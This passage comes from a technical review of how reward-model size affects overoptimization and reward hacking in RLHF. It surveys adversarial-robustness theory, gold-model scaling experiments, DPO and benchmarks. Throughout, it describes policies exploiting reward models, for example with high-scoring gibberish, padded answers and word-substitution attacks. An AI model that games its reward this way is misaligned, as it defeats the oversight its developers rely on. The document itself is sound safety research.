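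These networks had only about 10,000 and 140,000 parameters, and they learned everything from the comparisons. Pretrained reward models already represent many features of text, so results about size may not carry over to them. But the underlying problem persists in pretrained models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a test in which the training data contained a meaningless prefix that a reward model could mistake for a sign of quality. A standard reward model trained with the prefix did worse than one trained without it, by 11.4 points on familiar kinds of test data and 5.8 points on unfamiliar kinds.

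### What the training data must separate

A larger model may be able to represent a feature that a smaller one can't, but the training data must still distinguish that feature from its correlates. Suppose length and informativeness, measured in suitable units, are equal in every training answer. Scores based on informativeness, length or any weighted average of the two then fit the comparisons equally well. This would remain true with a larger model or more data of the same kind. If the trained model weights the two equally, a policy can gain 5 points by padding an answer with 10 units of length that add no value.

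Comparing a more informative answer with a longer one can correct this. Suppose one answer has an informativeness of 3 and a length of 1, and another has an informativeness of 1 and a length of 4. With equal weights they score 2.0 and 2.5, so the reward model scores the padded answer higher. If an annotator chooses the first answer, training on that label would tend to shift weight from length to informativeness. Capacity still matters because a model that cannot represent informativeness would gain much less from the label.

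The video game CoinRun, discussed in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), has the same ambiguity. The coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. For language data, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that many reward functions can explain the same preferences, however large the sample, and that a spurious feature may be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

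Benchmarks can contain the same correlates. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches datasets for surface features that predict the labels, and applies it to RewardBench2, a widely used test of reward models. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly wherever they appeared. Length was still associated with a doubling of the odds in a part designed to be neutral. None of the 95 candidate features was significant in the part on following precise instructions. A reward model can therefore earn some of its benchmark score from surface features, and this would not be detectable from the score alone.

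One remedy is to create comparisons that break the correlation. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes Crome, a framework that adds altered answers to the training data to teach the reward model to distinguish real improvements from changes of style.

Some features are hard to learn even when the inputs contain all the necessary information. In the itch-scratching task, a successful scratch requires contact with the right spot, movement since the last contact and limited force. Tien and colleagues gave the reward model all these measurements, removed the distractors, added data and enlarged the network, but the robot still failed to scratch. Its performance improved sharply only when they added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred.

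## What the theory of adversarial examples says about capacity

In the cases so far, reward models went wrong when a policy pushed some feature of its outputs beyond its range in the training data. A model can also misjudge an input that an attacker has altered only slightly from one it judges correctly, which is called an adversarial example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label a classifier gave to a photograph by altering each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

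Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too simple, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their complexity. They argued that the networks respond to their inputs in a nearly linear way, so many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a linear model multiplies 1,000 inputs by weights of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. Moving every input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically move the total by about 0.03. A model can therefore withstand random noise and still fail against a deliberate search. One linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when the attack shifted each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

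### The policy as an attacker

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, describe a policy in reinforcement learning as an adversary of its reward model, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. Many standard attacks use the reward model's gradient, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input, but a policy usually learns only from the score itself. It also learns only from outputs it samples, so a flaw that no sample hits doesn't affect training.

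In other ways the policy has more freedom. An attack on an image has to leave the picture looking the same, whereas a policy can rewrite its whole answer, within the limits of any KL penalty. The policy needs a change that works on many prompts, while an attacker can tailor one to each input. But if Goodfellow and colleagues are right, such changes should be common, because the direction of the change matters, not the exact starting point.

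Denying a policy access to a reward model's gradients is weak protection against exploitation. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a policy using only the scores from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on a leading benchmark. The policy learned to produce gibberish that almost always scored higher than good answers to the same prompts. Random strings scored far lower than those answers, so unfamiliar text alone did not earn high scores. The experiment had no KL penalty and deliberately moved the search outside natural language. A policy that starts from fluent text would be much less likely to find these outputs.

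### The law of robustness

A Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive a function is to changes in its input. It is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs, so it is the function's steepest slope. If L is 1, moving an input by a distance of 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.1. If L is 10, the same move can change it by 1.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a relation between this slope and the number of parameters. Suppose a model with p parameters is trained on n noisy data points, each consisting of d numbers and a label between −1 and 1. If the model fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, then

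L ≥ about √(nd/p).

With n = 10⁵ points of dimension d = 10³, a model with 10⁶ parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10. With 10⁸ parameters, the bound falls to about 1. Fitting n points usually takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd, which is a thousand times as many here. Beyond nd parameters, the law is no reason to enlarge the model, because a function with a slope of about 1 can already fit the data.

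The proof counts the functions a model can represent. In high dimensions, a function with gentle slopes takes nearly the same value at almost all typical inputs. For a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of a value far from its average is roughly e^(−d/L²). Fitting random labels of 1 or −1 requires such values at a large share of the n points, so the chance that this function fits them all is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p. For example, if nd = 10⁸, p = 10⁶ and L = 10, both terms in the exponent equal 10⁶, so the bound is about 1 and no longer rules out a fit. These estimates omit constants and logarithmic factors.

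### When a small model escapes the law

The theorem assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that functions that change slowly are nearly constant across them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy isoperimetry. For arbitrary data in a bounded region, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves only that L is at least about √(n/p). In the example with 10⁶ parameters, this weaker bound is 0.3 instead of 10.

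For reward models, the law's most important condition is that the training error must be lower than the variance of the noise in the ratings. Suppose that variance is 0.1. A model that predicted the true average rating of every answer would still have a squared error of 0.1 on those ratings, so a model with a lower training error has partly memorized the noise. The full bound also multiplies √(nd/p) by the gap between the noise variance and the training error, divided by the noise's standard deviation. At a training error of 0.05, this factor is 0.16, and a bound of 10 becomes 1.6.

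The law does not apply to a small model that does not fit the noise. In the extreme case, a model that gives every output the same score has a Lipschitz constant of zero, whatever its size. Not fitting the noise lowers accuracy only on the training labels, but a model too small to memorize noise may also be too small to capture some of the real pattern, and it will then score new outputs wrongly too.

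Bubeck and Sellke note that developers can also avoid the bound by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, can improve the trade-off only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the large network's size.

The law implies that a small model that fits the noise must be steep somewhere, but not that training will make a large model smooth. Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, a comparison they call highly speculative. Using rough guesses for the effective dimension of the images, they estimated from the law that a robust classifier would need 1 million to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

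### Why robust training needs capacity

Those experiments come from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their method, adversarial training, looks for the model weights θ that solve

minimize over θ: the average of [ maximum over allowed changes δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Each step of adversarial training uses an attack to find the change to the input x that most increases the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. A network with ordinary training labelled 99.2% of digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple attack. An adversarially trained network still labelled 89% correctly under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried.

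Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network and repeatedly doubled its size. When they trained the smallest networks against a strong attack, those networks gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training made them accurate. A robust classifier has to separate whole regions around the training images instead of single points, which can require a much more complicated boundary.

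Size helped less without adversarial training, and only against simple one-step attacks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) likewise found that larger networks resisted gradient-based attacks but not a stronger optimization-based attack.

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) proved that for some tasks a simple classifier can be accurate but not robust. In one such task, the label is 1 or −1, and each input is a long list of 1s and −1s, each of which matches the label with a probability of 0.51. With 100,000 numbers, their sum averages 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so the sign of the sum is almost always right. Random changes of up to 0.5 to each number hardly matter, but an attacker who moves every number by 0.5 against the label shifts the sum by 50,000, which reverses its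 sign. Every other linear classifier also fails on a substantial share of inputs under attacks of this size. A slightly more complex classifier that first rounds each number to 1 or −1 undoes the attack.

In Nakkiran's other example, one part of the input reveals the answer, but an attacker can erase that part with a small change. The rest of the input also determines the answer, but computing it takes exponential time. A simple classifier can be perfectly accurate by using the part that reveals the answer, while a robust one has to do the computation. A reward model that rates proofs by their confident tone is like the simple classifier, because recognizing the tone is much easier than checking the steps.

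### Results that favour smaller or simpler models

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, reached a different conclusion about capacity by analysing two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and only the second is trained. In their setup, labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise. Without an attacker, the error was lowest with infinitely many parameters. With a strong enough attacker, adding parameters generally made adversarially trained networks less robust, and the most robust networks had fewer parameters than data points.

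This result is compatible with the law of robustness, which assumes that the model fits the training labels very closely. Hassani and Javanmard question whether a robust model should fit them that closely, since fitting a noisy point exactly can worsen predictions around it. But their networks are much simpler than a reward model, and the true function in their setup is linear, so extra capacity does little to help represent it.

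Experiments on image classifiers help separate two effects of size. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) distinguish accuracy from stability. Stability is the share of inputs on which an attack cannot change the prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. A prediction is robust only if it is both correct and stable. They trained networks of three widths, using a setting λ to control how strongly training penalizes instability.

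| Relative width | Accuracy without attack, λ = 6 | Stability, λ = 6 | Accuracy under attack, λ = 6 | Best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 48.0% (λ = 9) |
| 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 55.6% (λ = 12) |
| 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 56.4% (λ = 18) |

At the same λ, wider networks were more accurate but less stable. The widest network did best under attack only after a large increase in λ. Developers who enlarge a model without retuning its training could therefore lose some of the benefit.

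The type of simple function also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues compared two shallow, low-capacity models, a linear classifier and a radial-basis network. The radial-basis network gives a confident answer only near certain learned points. The table also includes a deeper network, and the last two columns show how often each model confidently classified random noise as a digit.

| Model | Errors under attack | Confidence in those errors | Errors on random noise | Confidence in those errors |
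|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial-basis | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% | – |
| Deeper network | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.4% | 92.8% |

The radial-basis network misclassified many adversarial examples, but with almost no confidence. A radial-basis function falls back towards zero as an input moves away from the training data, whereas a linear function keeps rising. If a reward model fell back in the same way, making it a kind of conservative objective model, a policy would gain little from strange outputs. But radial-basis networks generalize poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deep versions that were both accurate and resistant to attack. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) later reported deep versions that resisted several attacks when they could decline to classify an input.

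### Which premises carry over to objective models

The theory's central premise applies to reward models because training pushes a policy toward high-scoring outputs, and so depends more on the reward model's worst errors than on its average ones. Good accuracy on ordinary outputs does not limit how large those worst errors can be. Nakkiran's fragile features also have clear counterparts in text, such as length and tone.

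The idea of a small, harmless change carries over less well to text. In research on images, the true label stays the same when the pixels change slightly, so any change in the prediction is an error. But in text, adding the word "not" can turn a correct answer into a dangerous one. A good reward model must therefore respond sharply to some small changes, so a low Lipschitz constant is not always desirable. The relevant error is a change in score when the true value stays the same.

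The meaning of d is also unclear for text. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons and represents each answer with 4,000 numbers. Then nd is 4 × 10⁸, and the law's bound is below 1 for reward models with either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. If each of an answer's 500 tokens has its own 4,000 numbers, nd is 2 × 10¹¹, and the bound is about 14 for the smaller model and 5 for the larger one. The law therefore gives a substantial reason to prefer the larger model only if d counts the numbers for every token.

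The law also requires that a model memorize the noise in its labels, and reward models may not do so. Tamber and colleagues found that a single pass through the comparisons worked best for theirs, which may be too little training to memorize the noise. If so, the law does not apply to models trained this way, whatever their size.

### Larger language models under attack

In recent experiments on language models, size mattered less than the law might suggest. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers, then attacked them by adding a short string of tokens to the end of a text. They counted only texts that a model had classified correctly before the attack, which separates robustness from accuracy.

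Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Two tasks, judging harmlessness and judging helpfulness, were based on the kind of human preference data used to train reward models. Larger models in the newer Qwen2.5 family seemed more robust on harmlessness but showed no clear advantage on helpfulness.

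Adversarial training made models of every size more robust, often cutting the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but used more computation. After training on adversarial strings at the end of a text, large models also resisted most attacks that placed the string slightly earlier, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning. Generalizing to new attacks could matter for reward models, since a policy will not repeat the exact attacks used in training.

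Other studies measure different things and disagree about size:

- *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that attacking larger Qwen2.5 models took more computation, especially with gradient-based attacks, but that robustness did not improve to match. The extra cost would not deter a policy, because the developer pays for each query to the reward model.
- *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) found no significant correlation between parameter count and attack success across ten leading models (−0.12).
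- *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) found that larger models were more robust when learning a task from examples in a prompt, some of which an attacker had altered. The trend had exceptions, with a 3-billion-parameter model slightly ahead of a 7-billion one in one test.
- *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested classifiers that detect harmful requests. In the LlamaGuard family, a model with 1 billion parameters was right 59.9% of the time and one with 8 billion 48.4%. In the ShieldGemma family, the figures were 62.4% with 2 billion and 54.7% with 9 billion.

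Results on images are more favourable to larger models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But that figure averages six tests, some of which use random perturbations or common image corruptions, so it partly reflects robustness to changes that weren't chosen to fool the model.

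The most relevant tests attack reward models themselves. Tamber and colleagues took answers that a reward model had correctly scored below a better answer, and tried to edit them so that they scored above it. Against a 3-billion-parameter model, simple edits to characters and words succeeded 93% of the time, and word replacements suggested by another language model succeeded 99% of the time. Neither method used gradients, and a gradient-based method succeeded 95% of the time, so hiding the gradients would have offered little protection. Combining several kinds of adversarial training cut the success rate of the simple edits to 63%, but word replacements still succeeded 97% of the time.

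Much larger reward models have adversarial examples too. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes successful attacks on models with 27 billion, 70 billion and 340 billion parameters. The attacking policy found different weaknesses in each. The largest, for example, sometimes gave unexpectedly high scores to answers without punctuation. Attacks on the two largest models did not transfer between them, although both belong to the Nemotron family. Moving to a larger reward model may therefore change which weaknesses a policy can exploit without making exploitation harder.

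## Experiments that vary the size of a trained reward model

Successful attacks show that reward models of many sizes misjudge some inputs, but they do not show how much harm results when a policy finds such inputs during ordinary training. Gao and colleagues measured this harm directly in a 2022 gold-model experiment, and most later studies base their designs on it.

### The gold-model experiment

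Gao and colleagues kept 10,000 of their 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained each reward model on the other 90,000. The reward models all used the GPT-3 architecture and differed only in parameter count, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. The policy always had 1.2 billion parameters and answered ordinary written instructions. The researchers optimized it with best-of-n and, separately, with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

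One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 samples, the reward model scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, the reward model scored a wrong answer about potholes highest, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the correct answer, "A sponge".

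Scores on single prompts jump around like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With d = √KL, the average gold score R, measured from the starting policy, is close to

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Both α and β are fitted to data. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly improvement turns into decline. β is not the strength of a KL penalty here. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

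The best-of-n curve αd − βd² has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(2β) − α²/(4β) = α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the height of the peak and the distance d at which it occurs. Since KL is d², the policy can move four times as far in KL before further optimization does harm. The table shows two hypothetical reward models with α = 1.

| KL (nats) | Samples needed | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.125 |
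|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.50 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 2.00 (peak) |

With the better reward model, the decline begins only after 24 million samples per prompt, far more than anyone would draw. A moderate fall in β can therefore remove overoptimization from best-of-n in practice, although the proxy score may still overstate the improvement.

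In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is βd, so the peak is even more sensitive to β. With α = 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the peak from 1.4 to 5.0 and moves it from 7 to about 400 nats.

### What changed with size

As the reward models grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, so the same value could be used for all the models. Larger reward models therefore allowed more optimization before quality fell, and produced better gold scores overall.

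Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, the failure of a reward model on outputs unlike its training data. They link random error to the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score. If this is right, larger reward models helped mainly by judging unfamiliar outputs better, as expected from the argument about missing considerations. But the division is only approximate. A reader of a forum post about the paper doubted that the effects could be separated so neatly. Leo Gao, the first author, replied that one kind of random error could be separated, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry".

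Two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters had near-chance accuracy and did not fit the trend, so Gao and colleagues left them out. Every proxy was smaller than the 6-billion-parameter gold model that supplied the labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about reward models larger than the source of their labels. All the proxies shared the gold model's architecture, and the largest were closest to it in size. These larger proxies may have imitated the gold model well partly because they resembled it, an advantage they would not have with human labels. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models could keep the results from applying to real settings.

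A KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL distance from the initial policy, but it did not raise the gold score. Its effect on quality was therefore like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Parameter count or accuracy?

Larger reward models were also more accurate in this experiment, so either size or accuracy could explain why they were more robust. Gao and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the cause. They predicted that two reward models with the same loss on test comparisons would be equally robust, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. They found what they call weak evidence for this in best-of-1,000 results from reward models of many sizes trained on different amounts of data. If the prediction holds, a small reward model trained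 on enough data to match a larger one's test loss would be no easier to exploit.

However, training repeatedly on the same comparisons helped little. A reward model that performs at chance has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Averaged across model sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same comparisons, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. Larger models needed about as many comparisons as small ones to do better than chance, though Gao and colleagues noted in 2022 that other internal OpenAI findings contradicted this.

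Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and periodically replace the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that dividing a run into k stages, each with its own reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. At d = 4, four stages would add 2.8 if β is 0.5 and 1.4 if β is 0.25. The least robust reward models would therefore gain most from replacement, but Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

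Developers cannot always enlarge the reward model, because they need a larger pretrained language model to start from, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* points out. That paper combines several reward models in the same kind of experiment.

### A larger policy

Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimizing each against reward models with 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Contrary to their expectations, it did not exploit the reward models more than the smaller policy did. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gaps between proxy and gold scores were almost the same.

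In the forum post, leogao called this "very preliminary evidence", and it comes from only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the trends might not hold for policies that could.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) also found that larger policies gain less when the reward model is fixed, and that larger reward models brought only modest gains in policy training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that scaling up the model being trained reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. The lowest rate, 11.9%, came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on clean data with an improved reward.

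### A 2026 test with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The policy generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. For testing, it generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They mainly studied how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, a relation Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly.

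Aouad and colleagues first proved a limit in a simplified model where the gold scores of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For a policy that stays within a KL divergence of K,

average gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the chance that a given answer suits the current prompt. The second term in the minimum comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and they contain no information about any others. On average, about 2pM of those answers suit the prompt, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The highest of m normal draws is on average at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean.

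If every answer suits every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by only a little more than a third, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also implies that the KL budget should grow with log M. A budget below that wastes data, and one above it risks overoptimization.

The formula does not include parameter count, so in this simplified model the same limit applies to reward models of every size. But the simplified model assumes that comparisons provide no information about answers outside the dataset. Real reward models do generalize to new answers, and the experiment required them to, because all the test prompts were new.

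The measured peaks were nevertheless close to linear in √(log M), as predicted, at all three proxy sizes. With consistent labels and best-of-n, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. For the smallest, a straight line in log M fitted almost as well (99.0%). An idealized form of reinforcement learning gave similar results.

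Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels, which the 2022 experiment left out. They drew each label at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The same curve still fitted the two smaller proxies, though less closely, at about 95% to 96%. They did not test the 4-billion-parameter proxy with noise, so the experiment does not show whether contradictory labels harm a more flexible reward model more.

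The study's only finding about size is that the relation between data and peak quality has the same shape for all three proxies. Aouad and colleagues fitted a separate line for each proxy and do not report whether the larger ones peaked higher. The proxies also cover only a sevenfold range of sizes, compared with a thousandfold range in 2022.

### When the policy is its own reward model

Some training methods dispense with a separate reward model. Suppose reinforcement learning maximizes a reward r with a KL penalty of strength c. The best policy then makes each output's probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/c), where π₀ is the starting policy. Solving for the reward gives

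r(y) = c · log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ] + a constant.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy then also acts as an implicit reward model, which scores an output by how much more likely training has made it.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They used policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL penalty, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summary to the one in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, quality rose and then fell. The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

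Under the same penalties, the smallest policy moved much further from its starting point than larger ones and began to overoptimize almost at once. The largest was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none. With weak penalties, however, the largest policies often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well length alone predicted the implicit reward. It predicted the reward much better in the 1-billion-parameter policy than in the larger ones. At every size, it also predicted the reward better when a small KL budget kept the policy close to its starting point. They suggest that a policy relies more on simple features such as length when its parameter count or KL budget limits its capacity.

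These results fit the view that small reward models miss considerations, but they cannot isolate the effect of the reward model's size. A larger implicit reward model is also a larger policy, which may write better summaries for other reasons. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that implicit reward models rely more on superficial cues in the wording than ordinary reward models trained on the same data, and generalize worse. The trend with size may therefore be stronger or weaker for reward models that are separate from the policy.

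Direct methods also have a weakness unrelated to size. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons: one annotator preferred the first answer to the second, and another preferred the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest when the two answers have gained or lost probability in equal proportion. If they started out equally likely, a policy that splits its outputs evenly between them minimizes the loss, but so does one that almost always gives the third answer, which no annotator has seen.

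### Static tests of reward models

Optimizing a policy against every reward model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers test reward models on fixed pairs of answers. The test in *HARVE*, RewardHackBench, contains 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. For most pairs, lawyers drafted or revised the good answer, and a language model rewrote it with one flaw, such as fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. The remaining pairs came from an existing benchmark.

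The table shows how often eight reward models preferred the good answer in the 967 test pairs. It also gives each model's result on the worst of the 13 kinds of flaw.

| Reward model | Parameters | All pairs | Worst kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 67.5% | 33.9% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 70.0% | 45.7% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 74.2% | 21.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 82.8% | 65.7% |
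| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% | 43.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1% | 60.9% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3 | 8 billion | 71.8% | 40.0% |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 79.9% | 61.4% |

The largest model did worse overall than one with 8 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. The two 8-billion-parameter models differed by 12 points, about the same as the gap between the smallest and largest models. The rank correlation between size and overall score is about 0.6, which is not statistically significant for eight models.

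The models also differ in training data and in the language models they started from, which can hide an effect of size. The two InternLM2 models are a closer comparison. The larger one scored ten points higher overall and did better on ten kinds of flaw, but it did worse on two of the three kinds that involve fake or unsupported authority. This suggests size helps within a family, though not against every flaw.

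A reward model's worst category may matter more than its average once a policy starts optimizing. The model with the best worst-category score in the table has 3 billion parameters. But the test contains only flaws that its designers thought of, and a policy might never produce them or might discover others.

### Why a more accurate reward model can teach worse

A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs has been a poor guide to how well its policy performs after training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies that performed differently. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that policies did best with moderately accurate reward models. Policies may have done worse with the others because they exploited them, but a policy can also do badly because it learns too slowly.

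Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed this second possibility in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. The relevant quantity is reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own outputs for one prompt. Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad answer equally often. A reward model that scores them 1 and 0 has a variance of 0.25, and one that scores them 0.55 and 0.45 has a variance of 0.0025. Both are perfectly accurate, but the policy gets a much weaker signal from the second.

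Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. If V is 100 times smaller, this minimum time is 4.6 times longer. They also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve a policy, while an almost completely inaccurate one improves it quickly. Because V depends on which outputs the policy tends to produce, the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another.

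To test this, they trained five reward models from the same 2.8-billion-parameter language model, so the results concern accuracy and reward variance, not parameter count. The training sets contained different shares of answers written by the policy. A sixth reward model ranked answers the same way as the gold model but with smaller differences between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale because multiplying every score by a constant would change the variance without improving the reward model.

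| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained half on the policy's answers | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on other answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with compressed scores improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, even the gold model improved the policy more slowly than one of the learned reward models did. After one pass, the improvement in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

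These results are about speed and do not show that accurate reward models are easier to exploit. Razin and colleagues say that accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit, and found that policies trained with them typically reached a given gold score with less KL divergence. In longer runs with a learned reward model, the gold score levelled off sooner than with the gold model and sometimes fell. For best-of-n, where only the ranking matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

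The experiment also shows that a static test can mislead, because reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own answers worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. In a further test with public reward models, one with 2 billion parameters had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy score, but gold scores did not rise to match because it was inaccurate. Size did not cause the inaccuracy, since another 2-billion-parameter model scored 88 on a standard benchmark, compared with 65 for the inaccurate one and 75 for a model with 8 billion parameters.

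*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), explains why some errors speed up learning. In a simple version of their model, the training signal for an output is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a policy gives a bad answer worth 0 69% of the time, a mediocre one worth 0.5 30% of the time, and an excellent one worth 1 the remaining 1%. The average reward is 0.16. The signal is 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the excellent one, so training first reinforces the mediocre answer. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01 and only the excellent answer has a positive signal.

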